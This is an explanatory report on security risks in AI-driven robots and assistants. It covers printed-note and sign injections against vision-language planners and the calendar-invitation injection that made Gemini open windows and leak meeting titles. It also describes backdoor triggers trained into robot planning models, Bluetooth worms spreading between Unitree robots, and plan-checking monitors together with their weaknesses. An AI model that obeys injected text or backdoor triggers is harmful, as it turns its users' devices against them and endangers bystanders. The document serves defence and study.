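| Type of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
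|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary label for a place | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New sorting rule | 6.7% | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| Notice claiming official or safety authority | 72.2% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| Direct contradiction of the command | 29.1% | 34.9% | 7.3% |
| All attacks | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |

A more detailed command did not make the models safer. The models never followed notes with a new sorting rule when the command only named a basket. When the command also stated the sorting rule, Gemini followed these notes in 38% of trials, perhaps because there was now a rule to replace.

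These results are weaker evidence than one would expect from 5,670 trials. The ten repetitions used the same photograph, at a setting that makes a model's answers nearly identical each time, and there were only five notes of each type. GPT-4o's 20% for new rules under the detailed command could come from a single note that worked every time.

In 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that the models read the notes and knowingly deferred to them. But their answer form asked for the explanation after the basket and the steps, so the explanation may be a justification added afterwards. They also argue that Qwen did well because it paid little attention to text, and that it always complied when it mentioned a note. But by their own counts, Qwen explicitly rejected the note in 20.2% of the failed attacks, about 345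 trials, and complied in about 90. So when it mentioned a note, it rejected it roughly four times out of five.

Three simple defences made the attacks less successful. Telling the model to ignore any text in the scene reduced the success rate to 6.7% for GPT-4o, 0.3% for Gemini and zero for Qwen. Asking the same model in a separate call to check the plan against the command reduced it to 4.1%, 2.9% and zero respectively. Detecting text in the photograph and covering it with a plain colour stopped every attack in 5,400 trials. But the attacks were not adapted to these defences, and a robot that sorts medicines can't work with the labels covered.

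The most successful notes were also the ones that a good worker might obey. If a basket has an "out of service" notice on it, putting fruit in it anyway is not obviously right. But the robot can't tell whether the supervisor or an attacker put the notice there.

### How close the tested machines are to deployed ones

Neither team tested a manufacturer's driving software. DriveLM resembles a deployed car in its task and street images, but a general-purpose model with no special training for driving made its decisions. Burbano and colleagues note that CHAI does not work on simpler perception networks, which recognise objects but cannot follow a sentence. A separate emergency brake that acts on measured distances might stop a car whatever its model decided, though none of their tests included one.

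Drones may more closely resemble the systems in the experiments, because some commercial flight controllers already let an operator connect an off-the-shelf model. The sorting arm was a real product, but the researchers wrote the planning step themselves. In The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, Alvaro Cardenas, one of CHAI's designers, says he expects vision-language models to play a major role in future robots. For cars, at least, CHAI is better evidence about designs manufacturers might choose than about those now on the road.

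### From an invitation to an open window

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini assistants, which people were already using on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. They attacked only their own accounts and devices.

A Gemini assistant is a small multi-agent system. A central model, the orchestrator, talks to the user, plans the work and passes tasks to specialised agents for email, the calendar, home devices and the phone's apps. To contain attacks, Google allowed only the orchestrator to start another agent and kept each agent's working material private, so the orchestrator received only that agent's output.

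The attacker needs the victim's email address to send a meeting invitation with instructions in its title. Depending on the user's settings, Google Calendar adds invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default setting, and an attacker who is the victim's spouse or colleague would count as a known sender.

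The attack starts only when the user asks the assistant about upcoming meetings. The orchestrator then starts the calendar agent, which returns a list of events that includes the attacker's title. The title is now part of the orchestrator's context, the text it uses to work out its next step. Following the instructions in the title, the orchestrator waits until the user says something ordinary, such as "thanks", and then starts the home agent, which opens a window or switches on the boiler.

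The attack breaks neither of Google's rules. The calendar agent never starts another agent, and its working material stays private. But its output can contain text written by a stranger, and the orchestrator, which has the most privileges, reads that output.

On Android phones, the researchers also made the assistant join a video call that showed the user to the attacker, and open a web address that revealed the phone's approximate location. In another demonstration, the assistant sent the titles of six of the user's meetings to an outside website. The researchers also outlined a version of the attack that would spread by email. Nassi, Cohen and another colleague had already built self-replicating prompts for that kind of attack.

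The instructions in the invitation can outlast a single conversation. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which divides this attack into stages like those of conventional malware, notes that they can take effect again when the user asks about the calendar, though not every time. Deleting the event would remove them, but the user would first have to recognise it as malicious.

### How the researchers rated the danger

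Nassi and colleagues adapted a method that carmakers use to assess cyber risks. They rate an attack's impact by the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for the equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge, preparation time and user involvement it needs. Higher scores mean an easier attack. In the text, most of the attacks score 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2. The average is 2.5, which counts as "very likely" because the threshold is 2.4.

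The researchers rated four of the fourteen attacks critical: filming the user, opening the windows, stealing emails and the version that spreads. They rated two very high, four high, three medium and one low. Ten of the fourteen were therefore high or worse, which is 71%, although the paper gives 73%. They rated opening the windows critical because somebody could photograph the user at home, and rated the risk of burglary one step lower, as severe.

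They then estimated the likelihood again, assuming Google had adopted defences such as asking the user before an action that draws on outside data. They scored the attacker's task 1, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 2. All the attacks dropped to medium risk or below.

These ratings are uncertain. "Likelihood" here means how easy the attack is, and the researchers had no data on how often anyone tries it. Small changes in the scores would also change the ratings. If one of the original six scores were a point lower, the average would fall to 2.33 and no attack would be critical. With the defences, the average is 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely", and adding a point to one score would raise the worst attacks to high. The researchers did not attack a defended assistant, so the scores with defences are their judgement of how hard an attack would become.

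### Google's response and a second invitation attack

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. In a statement reprinted in the paper, Google said that it had prioritised the problem and introduced defences for all users before the paper came out. The assistant now asks for confirmation before sensitive actions, including controlling devices and acting across applications. Google also improved its filters for suspicious links and hidden instructions. It called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had sent it videos of the attacks working on its live products. Google said that internal tests with the original attacks and many variations confirmed that the defences worked, but the paper contains no independent test.

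In January 2026, Miggo Security disclosed another attack on Gemini through a calendar invitation. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reports that the instructions were in the event's description this time, and took effect when the user asked an ordinary question about the schedule. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Miggo's head of research, Liad Eliyahu, as saying that the attack exposed private meeting data and created deceptive calendar events. The attack could do this within the calendar, so a check on actions that cross between applications would not necessarily have caught it. Google has since fixed this flaw too, according to OECD's *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposes Private Calendar Data* (2026).

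Google blocked the demonstrated attacks, but a calendar invitation could still deliver instructions to the assistant. The Decoder reports that even Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the Gray Swan contest, followed an injected instruction at least once in more than 30% of test cases when testers had ten attempts.

### Separating control from data

A more reliable approach is to limit what a misled model can do. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, does this by separating control (which actions the assistant takes, in what order) from data (the content it handles). Schroeder de Witt describes its three parts. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan. A quarantined model reads untrusted content such as emails but cannot use tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, carries out the plan, records where each piece of data came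 from, and checks every tool call against a policy before allowing it.

Suppose the user asks, "What meetings do I have today?" Before the system opens the calendar, the privileged model writes a plan to fetch today's events, have the quarantined model summarise them and show the summary. The plan contains no call to the home agent, and nothing in the calendar can add one. A malicious event title could still mislead the quarantined model into putting false or offensive words in the summary.

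The policy check is necessary when the plan uses untrusted data. If the user asks the assistant to turn on the heating an hour before the first meeting, the plan includes a call to the home agent, and the time comes from the calendar. An attacker who sends an invitation for four in the morning can make the heating come on at three. The interpreter records that this time came from an outside invitation, so a policy can require the user's confirmation first. The attacker still can't open a window, because the plan has no step for that.

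According to Schroeder de Witt, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents that use tools, while completing a comparable share of the tasks. Its guarantee depends on a complete policy, and somebody has to decide which data may go where.

Google's Chrome browser uses a looser design, partly inspired by CaMeL. Its planning model reads web pages, so Google calls it "inherently vulnerable to indirect prompt injection". A separate model checks each proposed action. Google Cloud explains that this second model receives only a description of the action and can veto it. A malicious page therefore can't send instructions directly to the second model. But the check still depends on a language model's judgement, whereas CaMeL's interpreter applies fixed rules.

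### A robot that has to read

CaMeL only partly transfers to robots. For the drone in the landing test, a privileged model could write a plan to photograph both roofs, choose the one without people and land there. No sign could then make the drone switch itself off or fly to another district. But a sign on the crowded roof could still change which roof the drone identifies as empty, and the plan allows it to land on either.

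Both research teams measured attacks of this kind. CHAI made models choose the wrong roof, car or driving action from the permitted options, and the notes on the sorting table mostly made them choose the wrong basket. A fixed plan would have prevented few, if any, of these errors.

Assistants that operate a computer by looking at its screen have a similar problem. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to them by having the planner write out every branch before any untrusted content appears. As the task proceeds, another model looks at the screen and reports which branch applies. An attacker can't add a branch, but a fake button can mislead the second model into choosing a harmful branch already in the plan. The paper calls this branch steering.

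*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents a defence called COBRA, which checks the requests that the assistant sends to websites and tools. Given a list of a site's approved operations, COBRA can allow some operations and block others. But it cannot yet judge the meaning of free-form text, or check values that never appear in a request. The paper leaves open how an assistant whose planner never sees the screen should recover when something unexpected happens.

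Both gaps would matter more for a robot. A command to turn left looks the same whether the road is clear or full of pedestrians, so checking the command alone doesn't help. Engineers want vision-language models in vehicles mainly for situations nobody foresaw, and a plan written in advance has no branch for those.

Verifying who put up a sign is practical only in some places. A hospital could program its robots to accept instructions only from coded labels that its staff print. On a public street, as Burbano and colleagues point out, a vehicle has no fixed list of people to trust. It has to respond to a road worker holding up a sign, which it could not do if it blocked all text.

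A robot could instead process text separately from the rest of what it sees. The drone's model doesn't need text to judge whether a roof is empty, so the software can cover any writing in the image before the model sees it. A delivery robot does need to read door numbers, but its reading model can be restricted to returning a number, which the software compares with the address. A sentence written on the door is then never passed on. An attacker can still put up a false number, but that only misdirects the parcel.

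Signs in free-form language are harder to restrict in this way. A vehicle maker could adopt the rule that an unverified sign may make the vehicle more cautious but never less. A sign could then stop a car, but could not send it through a crossing with pedestrians on it. Anyone with a printer could still hold up traffic, and one wording might work on every car that runs the same model. The rule also works only if there is a cautious option. A car can usually slow down, but a drone about to run out of power has to land somewhere.

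## A Bluetooth flaw that could spread from robot to robot

In September 2025, security researchers published a flaw in robots made by Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, that could let a worm spread over Bluetooth. A worm makes each compromised machine attack the next, so the attacker only has to reach one. A misleading printed sign can affect every machine that passes it, but those machines don't spread the attack to others. The Unitree flaw was an ordinary programming error and did not depend on AI. AI models can also carry hidden flaws, which a supplier of models or training data could pass on to many robot makers.

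### How a nearby device gains control

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found the Bluetooth flaw, known as UniPwn, in Unitree's four-legged robots (Go2 and B2) and humanoids (G1 and H1). IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) calls it the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of.

The robots use Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link, for their initial setup. The owner's phone sends the robot the name and password of a Wi-Fi network to join. Unitree had written the encryption keys for this exchange into the robots' software, and Makris had published them in July. To pass as an authorised user, a sender only had to encrypt one fixed word with these keys. The robot then inserted the network name and password into a system command and ran it as root, the account with full control of the machine. An attacker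 could therefore send a command in place of the network name, and the robot would run it.

This is the same confusion of data and commands as in SQL injection, and programmers know how to prevent both. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from a group of security researchers in Austin, Texas, notes that the setup script does not neutralise commands in its input. Proper authentication would keep strangers out, but any authorised user could still gain full control until Unitree also fixed the script.

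The attack needs only a Bluetooth radio and a computer, and every one of these robots has both, so a compromised robot could search for others in range and attack them in the same way. Makris and Finisterre inferred this from the design. The inference is sound, but their published demonstration only reboots a robot. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that a real attacker could install software that starts up with the robot, sends out its data and blocks updates to its built-in software. A worm that blocked updates would be hard to remove.

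One flaw affected four products because they share software. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the US vulnerability database, all Unitree models run firmware derived from the same codebase. This is a common-mode failure, in which many machines fail together because they share a component. The shared code could also let a worm pass from a robot dog to a humanoid.

### Four months of warning and an incomplete repair

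The researchers first contacted Unitree on 14 May 2025. AHA! records that on 20 July the company said a fix might take years. Unitree stopped replying that month, and the researchers published their findings on 20 September. Nine days later, the company announced on LinkedIn that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. On 7 October, AHA! confirmed that recent updates had not fixed the flaw.

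Police in Nottinghamshire, England, were already testing a Go2, and Makris said they had ignored his attempt to warn them. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot-security company Alias Robotics, advised owners to disable Bluetooth and connect their robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks. He added that owners would have to hack the robots to secure them properly.

Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) also examined the G1 more broadly in *Cybersecurity AI*. They found that it sent sensor and status data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator, yet they called its security architecture the most mature they had seen in commercial robotics. If they are right, other makers' robots may be no safer, and researchers may have found more flaws in Unitree's robots partly because they are cheap and easy to buy.

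More advisories followed in 2026. In February, *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, warned that attackers could obtain the key material protecting Unitree's firmware updates and alter an update without the robot rejecting it. The weakness appeared to affect every model Unitree then sold, although nobody had publicly documented a way to deliver an altered update.

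In August, the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more ways to gain root access to the G1 EDU. One of them, like UniPwn almost a year earlier, exploited the feature that sets up Wi-Fi over Bluetooth, though through somewhat different errors. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) states that an attacker in range needs neither pairing nor a password, and that firmware up to version 1.5.2 is vulnerable.

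*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Laflamme also showed how a compromised G1 could attack others nearby. Unitree corrected a check in its cloud service in July, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), but in late August owners still had no firmware version confirmed to fix either flaw.

### What happened in Shanghai

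In late 2025, several outlets reported that one hijacked humanoid robot had passed an attack on to another at GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai. Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025) reports that Qu Shipei and Xu Zikai of the security firm DARKNAVY took over a Unitree humanoid with a spoken command that exploited a flaw in its built-in AI agent, then used the robot to infect others. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* adds that the second robot was offline and that the attack reached it by short-range radio.

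There is good evidence that DARKNAVY can take over a single robot. Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* describes Qu doing this in front of its reporter. After about a minute, the humanoid stopped responding to its controller, and on Qu's command it rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. At a hacker congress in Germany that December, the researchers made a robot punch a test dummy when it heard a codeword, according to heise online's *39C3*.

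The evidence for robot-to-robot spread is weaker, because it comes from a blog and a digest of other outlets' reports. Fanatical Futurist describes researchers using one robot to attack others, not a worm that spreads unattended. The short-range radio link is consistent with the flaw that Makris and Finisterre had published in September, but DARKNAVY may have used a different flaw. The demonstration makes robot-to-robot attacks more credible but doesn't show how far one would get outside a competition.

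One way to separate AI flaws from ordinary ones is to ask whether the attack would still work on a robot without an AI model. UniPwn would. The spoken command in Shanghai apparently would not, because it exploited the robot's AI agent, although the radio attack on the next robot may have been entirely conventional. Chatbot software can also have ordinary flaws. Laflamme's other attack on the G1 passes through its chatbot software, but INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) attributes it to a connection without authentication, a badly protected key and an upload function that lets the sender choose where a file goes, a fault that software without AI could also have.

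### Why distance both limits and helps a worm

A Bluetooth worm can only reach robots within radio range, so its spread depends on how many other vulnerable robots each infected one meets before someone removes the worm. If the average is below one, the outbreak dies out. A robot that never leaves a private house may meet none, while in a warehouse where thirty robots pass one another all day, a single infected robot could reach all the others.

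The risk of spread is greatest where robots gather. If a repair workshop takes in one infected robot and ten others come within range of it during the week, all ten could go home infected, even if their owners live far apart and have never connected their robots to each other. A worm that spreads over the internet doesn't need its targets to be near each other, but a company can often block it with a firewall at the edge of its network. That firewall can't block a worm that spreads over Bluetooth, because traffic between two robots in the same room never passes through it.

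Infected robots can also move towards their targets. Unitree robots have reportedly served in bomb disposal and hostage situations, and AHA! describes how an attacker at such a scene could take over the robot sent in, then walk it back towards the other robots. The attacker would only need to be near the first robot. If an infected robot has an internet connection, someone on another continent could use it as a Bluetooth transmitter inside the building.

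Taking robots off the network closes that remote route and protects the network's other computers. But it leaves the vulnerable Bluetooth link open, because that link exists to set up robots that are not yet on Wi-Fi. An offline robot may also miss the update that would fix the flaw. Owners would have to switch off Bluetooth too, or keep the robots out of range of one another, which is hardly practical for a team that works together.

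Unitree could have stopped the attack more easily than any owner. It could have given each robot its own key, or opened the setup link for only a few minutes after someone pressed a button on the robot, so that a passing machine would rarely find it open. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* points out that real-world spread also depends on how operators configure and patch their robots. The published cases are demonstrations and predictions, and none describes an outbreak among robots in ordinary use.

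### A trigger hidden in the planning model

A supplier can deliver the same flaw to many robots before they leave the factory, whereas a worm has to travel from robot to robot. Many experimental robots use a language model to turn a request such as "make coffee" into a list of actions. Few robot makers train such a model themselves. Most adapt a general one with a small add-on, often using data or files from elsewhere.

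Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025), in *MuTRAP*, showed how an attacker could hide a backdoor in the add-on. The team at Binghamton University in New York presented the work at a robotics conference in 2026. Their attacker either supplies the training data or does the tuning, and cannot touch the robot's hardware or the general model. The add-on is a soft prompt, a short series of trained numbers that the system places before each request. The attacker's software adjusts the soft prompt P to minimise

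E[L(F(P, x), y)] + E[L(F(P, x, τ), y*)],

where F is the unchanged general model, x the request, y the proper plan, τ a trigger word and y* the attacker's plan. L measures how far the model's plan is from the desired one, and E averages over the training examples. The left-hand term keeps the robot useful when the trigger is absent, and the right-hand term makes it follow the attacker's plan when the trigger is there.

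The researchers tested seven open models, none larger than about 8 billion parameters, on household tasks. With a trigger in the request, 97% to 100% of the attacker's steps appeared in the plan. Preparatory steps such as finding a knife counted, so a plan could score points without including the final harm, but this makes little difference at such high rates. Without a trigger, harmful steps almost never appeared.

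A buyer would struggle to notice the backdoor through ordinary testing. In a household simulator, planners without the backdoor completed between 37% and 69% of six simple tasks on average, depending on the model, while those with it did slightly better, at 45% to 71%.

An attacker may want many triggers in case the owner discovers one, but unrelated words can then set off the harmful plan too, which could expose the backdoor. This happened up to 71.6% of the time when the researchers trained a model on ten triggers chosen by hand or at random. Choosing the triggers by optimisation reduced the rate to 2.5%.

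In the physical demonstration, a robot arm on a wheeled base received a request to serve an apple, with a trigger word at the end. It put the apple on a board, picked up a toy knife and cut at a toy hand.

This attacker needs access twice, once to plant the backdoor and again to get a strange word into a request. *From Prompt to Physical Action* (Xie and Wei-Kocsis, 2026) removed the need for later access by using an ordinary phrase, "robot car", as the trigger, which the user would eventually say without knowing its effect. The backdoor was hidden in an adapter, a small file of changes to a model. Developers often share adapters online. The attack worked in 83% of attempts on average, in simulation and on a small robot car.

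The attack was reliable only when the poisoned model had learned to produce the exact command format that the robot's control software expected. Backdoors that changed only the model's plain-language instructions often failed to move the robot. This limits how many manufacturers one poisoned adapter could affect, unless they use the same format. Similarly, a soft prompt works only with the model it was trained for. Poisoned training data could affect more manufacturers, because each might use it to tune a different model. Neither team tested whether a real supplier could pass a backdoor to several manufacturers.

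### Checking the plan step by step

The Binghamton group also built a defence, *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), which uses a second language model to judge each action before the robot carries it out. The system removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room and keeps a record of what has changed. It needs this record because harmless steps can combine into a harmful plan. For example, throwing away a cardboard box is fine unless the robot put someone's medicine in it earlier.

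For the test, the researchers started with 750 harmless household plans and inserted harmful sequences, sometimes scattering the harmful steps among ordinary ones. They compared PROTEA with a simpler check in which the same model reads the whole plan once. Precision is the share of alarms that were justified, and recall is the share of harmful plans caught.

| Judging model | Precision, one reading | Precision, PROTEA | Recall, one reading | Recall, PROTEA |
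|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 80.7% | 94.0% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 75.4% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 68.9% | 95.5% | 94.6% |

For these three models, PROTEA mostly added false alarms. Because they saw only one action at a time, they flagged the robot for merely walking towards a rubbish bin. PROTEA helped three other models, which had caught only 51% to 79% of harmful plans in one reading. A manufacturer with a capable model would do better with the simpler check, at least on this test. A much larger share of the alarms would be false in a real home than in the test, because almost every plan there is harmless.

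Shiqi Zhang, who worked on both papers, considers PROTEA "reasonably accurate", according to Popular Science. But the researchers inserted the harmful steps themselves, so the results do not measure how well PROTEA would catch plans from a backdoored model, or from an attacker who had practised against the judging model. PROTEA also relies on the judging model being trustworthy. If the planning and judging models came from the same supplier, one backdoor might affect both.

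Checking also takes time. Xie and Wei-Kocsis found that checking with a second model cut their attack's success rate from 83% to 20% but increased the delay between request and movement from under a second to 8 or 9 seconds. That delay may be acceptable for a kitchen robot starting a task, but not for a robot that has to react when a person steps in front of it.

A plan checker would not stop an attacker who had taken over the robot through Bluetooth. DARKNAVY's researchers told Yicai Global that once they had control, they bypassed the official controller and drove the motors directly. An attacker with that access doesn't need the planner to produce a harmful plan, and could switch off any checker running on the same computer. A separate circuit that limits the arm's speed and force would still work if the main computer cannot change its settings.

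## Robotaxi fleets that stop in the street

A fleet can also fail all at once without a worm or a backdoor, because its machines rely on the same services. Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, typically share a remote support team, a mobile network and a set of rules about when to stop. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Robotaxis belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked streets. Nobody had attacked them, but someone who wanted to block a city's streets could target the systems they rely on.

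### From dark signals to blocked streets

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car sends the company's remote staff a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and that they had worked well enough in smaller power cuts.

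In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) gives the city's account, drawing on police, fire and emergency-call records. The table combines both accounts.

| Time | Event |
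|---|---|
| 12:00 | Some traffic lights are already dark |
| 2:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out, meets a stopped Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
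| 5:32 | Firefighters set out for another fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of their vehicles |
| About 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 | The city receives more reports of trouble than at any other time that day |

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of them the car drove on by itself, which leaves fewer than 64 that someone had to clear by hand. Waymo says ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. Its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, so most crossings happened without a long stop, even if every long stop was at a different dark signal. The long stops still blocked streets across the city.

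The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. SFMTA considers these figures an undercount, because staff had more urgent things to do than fill in reports. It also admits that the delays caused by the cars are hard to separate from those caused by the power cut.

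In its filing, Waymo attributes the slow answers to the number of requests. According to LightSource, a Waymo spokesperson had earlier also mentioned the power cut's "impact on local connectivity". Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile networks failed too, so some cars may have had trouble reaching the remote staff. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure".

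### Why a short surge causes long delays

On an ordinary day, cars need help for unrelated reasons. If each of 829 cars needed help 1% of the time, about eight would be waiting at any moment, and a small team could cope. In a power cut, hundreds of cars need help at once for the same reason. This is a common-mode failure, as with the shared code in Unitree's robots, but here the shared component is the team that helps the cars.

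Waymo has not published how many requests its staff received or could handle, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose a remote team can clear 60 requests a minute, and 150 arrive every minute for ten minutes. The queue grows by 90 a minute, so 900 cars are waiting at the end. Clearing them takes another 15 minutes, even if no more requests arrive. If the team answers in order, the last car to ask waits 15 minutes.

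In practice, requests don't stop. If a is the rate during the surge, c the team's capacity, T the length of the surge and b the rate afterwards, the time needed to clear the queue is

(a − c)T / (c − b).

A team that works close to capacity on a normal day recovers very slowly from a surge. If 30 new requests arrive each minute after the surge, the queue takes 30 minutes to clear. If 50 arrive, it takes 90 minutes, because the team can answer only ten requests a minute from the backlog.

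The formula optimistically assumes that one answer frees one car. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noticed in pictures of the power cut that some robotaxis were blocking others. A remote worker who answers the second car in a line can't get it moving until someone has freed the first. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculates, based on what he has seen in the wider industry, that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays escalate beyond what a staff shortage would explain.

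Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so cars there send fewer requests. In the invented example, if the company noticed the surge after two minutes and cut requests to 30 a minute, only 180 cars would be waiting, and the team would catch up in six minutes.

### Baidu's cars in Wuhan

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of Chinese technology company Baidu, had a more sudden stoppage in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that calls to the police began at 8:57 p.m. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic police officer's estimate of 100 or more stopped cars, while ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) gives 80 to 100. According to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis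 froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026), some stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads, with traffic passing on both sides.

Police said nobody was hurt, but ifeng reports that there were several rear-end collisions and that one passenger spent almost two hours on an elevated road before police came.

The cause is still not officially known. Police cited an unspecified "system failure". An automated message in one car gave a "network issue" as the cause, according to Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. ifeng states, without naming a source, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and then stopped where they were, as programmed. Neither Baidu nor the government had published an explanation by late July, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), or by early September, according to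 FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

If the cars in Wuhan did lose their connection, extra remote staff would not have helped, although they might have in San Francisco. In San Francisco, the lights had been out for about five hours before the requests surged, but Baidu apparently had no such warning.

Chinese authorities stopped issuing new robotaxi licences nationwide in April, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. They gradually resumed after a safety review ended in late June. ifeng reports that a draft mandatory national standard would require cars to handle the loss of their connection or of remote help by themselves. That would remove the dependence that probably caused the Wuhan stoppage, provided the cars can find somewhere to stop without remote help.

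### The people who have to clear the road

When a Waymo car blocks San Francisco's firefighters, they first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it can release the controls so that a firefighter can drive the car away. Much of this procedure depends on someone at Waymo answering, and on 20 December the company was hard to reach.

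Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times that day, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes. They spent most of that time on hold, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Meanwhile, calls to the emergency number were about 40% above average. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly. In an earlier, smaller incident in the city on 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

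The city can't easily plan for the next stoppage, because Waymo treats the detailed records of where and for how long its cars stopped as confidential. It initially claimed the December totals were confidential too, then released them voluntarily. SFMTA wants state regulators to make robotaxi companies disclose these records to cities, write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets, and test the plans in joint exercises. Waymo told the regulator that the power cut had raised no safety issue that required new rules.

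Another stoppage on 4 July 2026 weakened Waymo's case. Dozens of its cars stalled in traffic after a fireworks show and trapped public shuttle buses, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Several of the cars had run out of battery, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). An alert for dark traffic signals doesn't help with crowds, and a remote worker can't move a car with a flat battery. Sam Gebler, president of the firefighters' union, told KQED that when the first car in a line can't determine how to proceed, the rest get stuck too.

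San Francisco's mayor asked the state for stricter standards after that night because he has little power to set them himself. The state has more power, and in November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after three of them drove into a construction zone (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then stopped offering freeway rides in every city. A regulator can keep a fleet off the road until the company fixes a fault, but it can't act quickly enough to help an ambulance stuck behind a stopped car.

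### Stopping a fleet on purpose

An attacker could cause a stoppage like these without breaking into a car, either by giving many cars a reason to ask for help at the same time or by cutting them off from the people who answer. Switching off traffic lights across a district might reproduce the December surge, and disabling the mobile network or the company's servers might reproduce what seems to have happened in Wuhan. Both attacks are difficult, and cybersecurity rules written for the car itself would do little to prevent either. Flooding the hotline with false calls would be easier. It wouldn't stop any cars, but it would keep real dispatchers waiting.

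Ordering cars is even easier. In 2025 Riley Walz, a San Francisco programmer, claimed that about 50 people had ordered Waymo cars to the same dead-end street at the same time. He called it a denial-of-service attack, which means flooding a computer service with more requests than it can handle. He said it was a joke, and 50 cars in a dead end are mostly a nuisance. Every order came from a real customer with a valid account, so checking identities would not have prevented it. The company could prevent it by limiting how many cars it sends to one street, whoever orders them.

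One of Waymo's repairs, an alert for a surge of requests, is useful whether the cause is a fire or sabotage. The blackout marker is riskier because it makes cars ask a human less often before they cross. Anyone who could set it falsely would reduce human checks on every car in the district. Waymo hasn't described how it protects the marker.

### When stopping is the safe choice

The operators have a good argument for stopping a single car. If it can't tell whether cross traffic will give way, waiting for a person to look is safer than guessing. Waymo's cars have also done harm by driving on. The company recalled nearly 4,000 of them in May 2026 after some drove into flooded roads in Texas (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026). It then tightened the limits on driving in bad weather. In November its cars stopped in San Francisco's flooded streets and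 blocked junctions (Engadget, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). The tighter limits may have contributed, though nobody has shown that they did.

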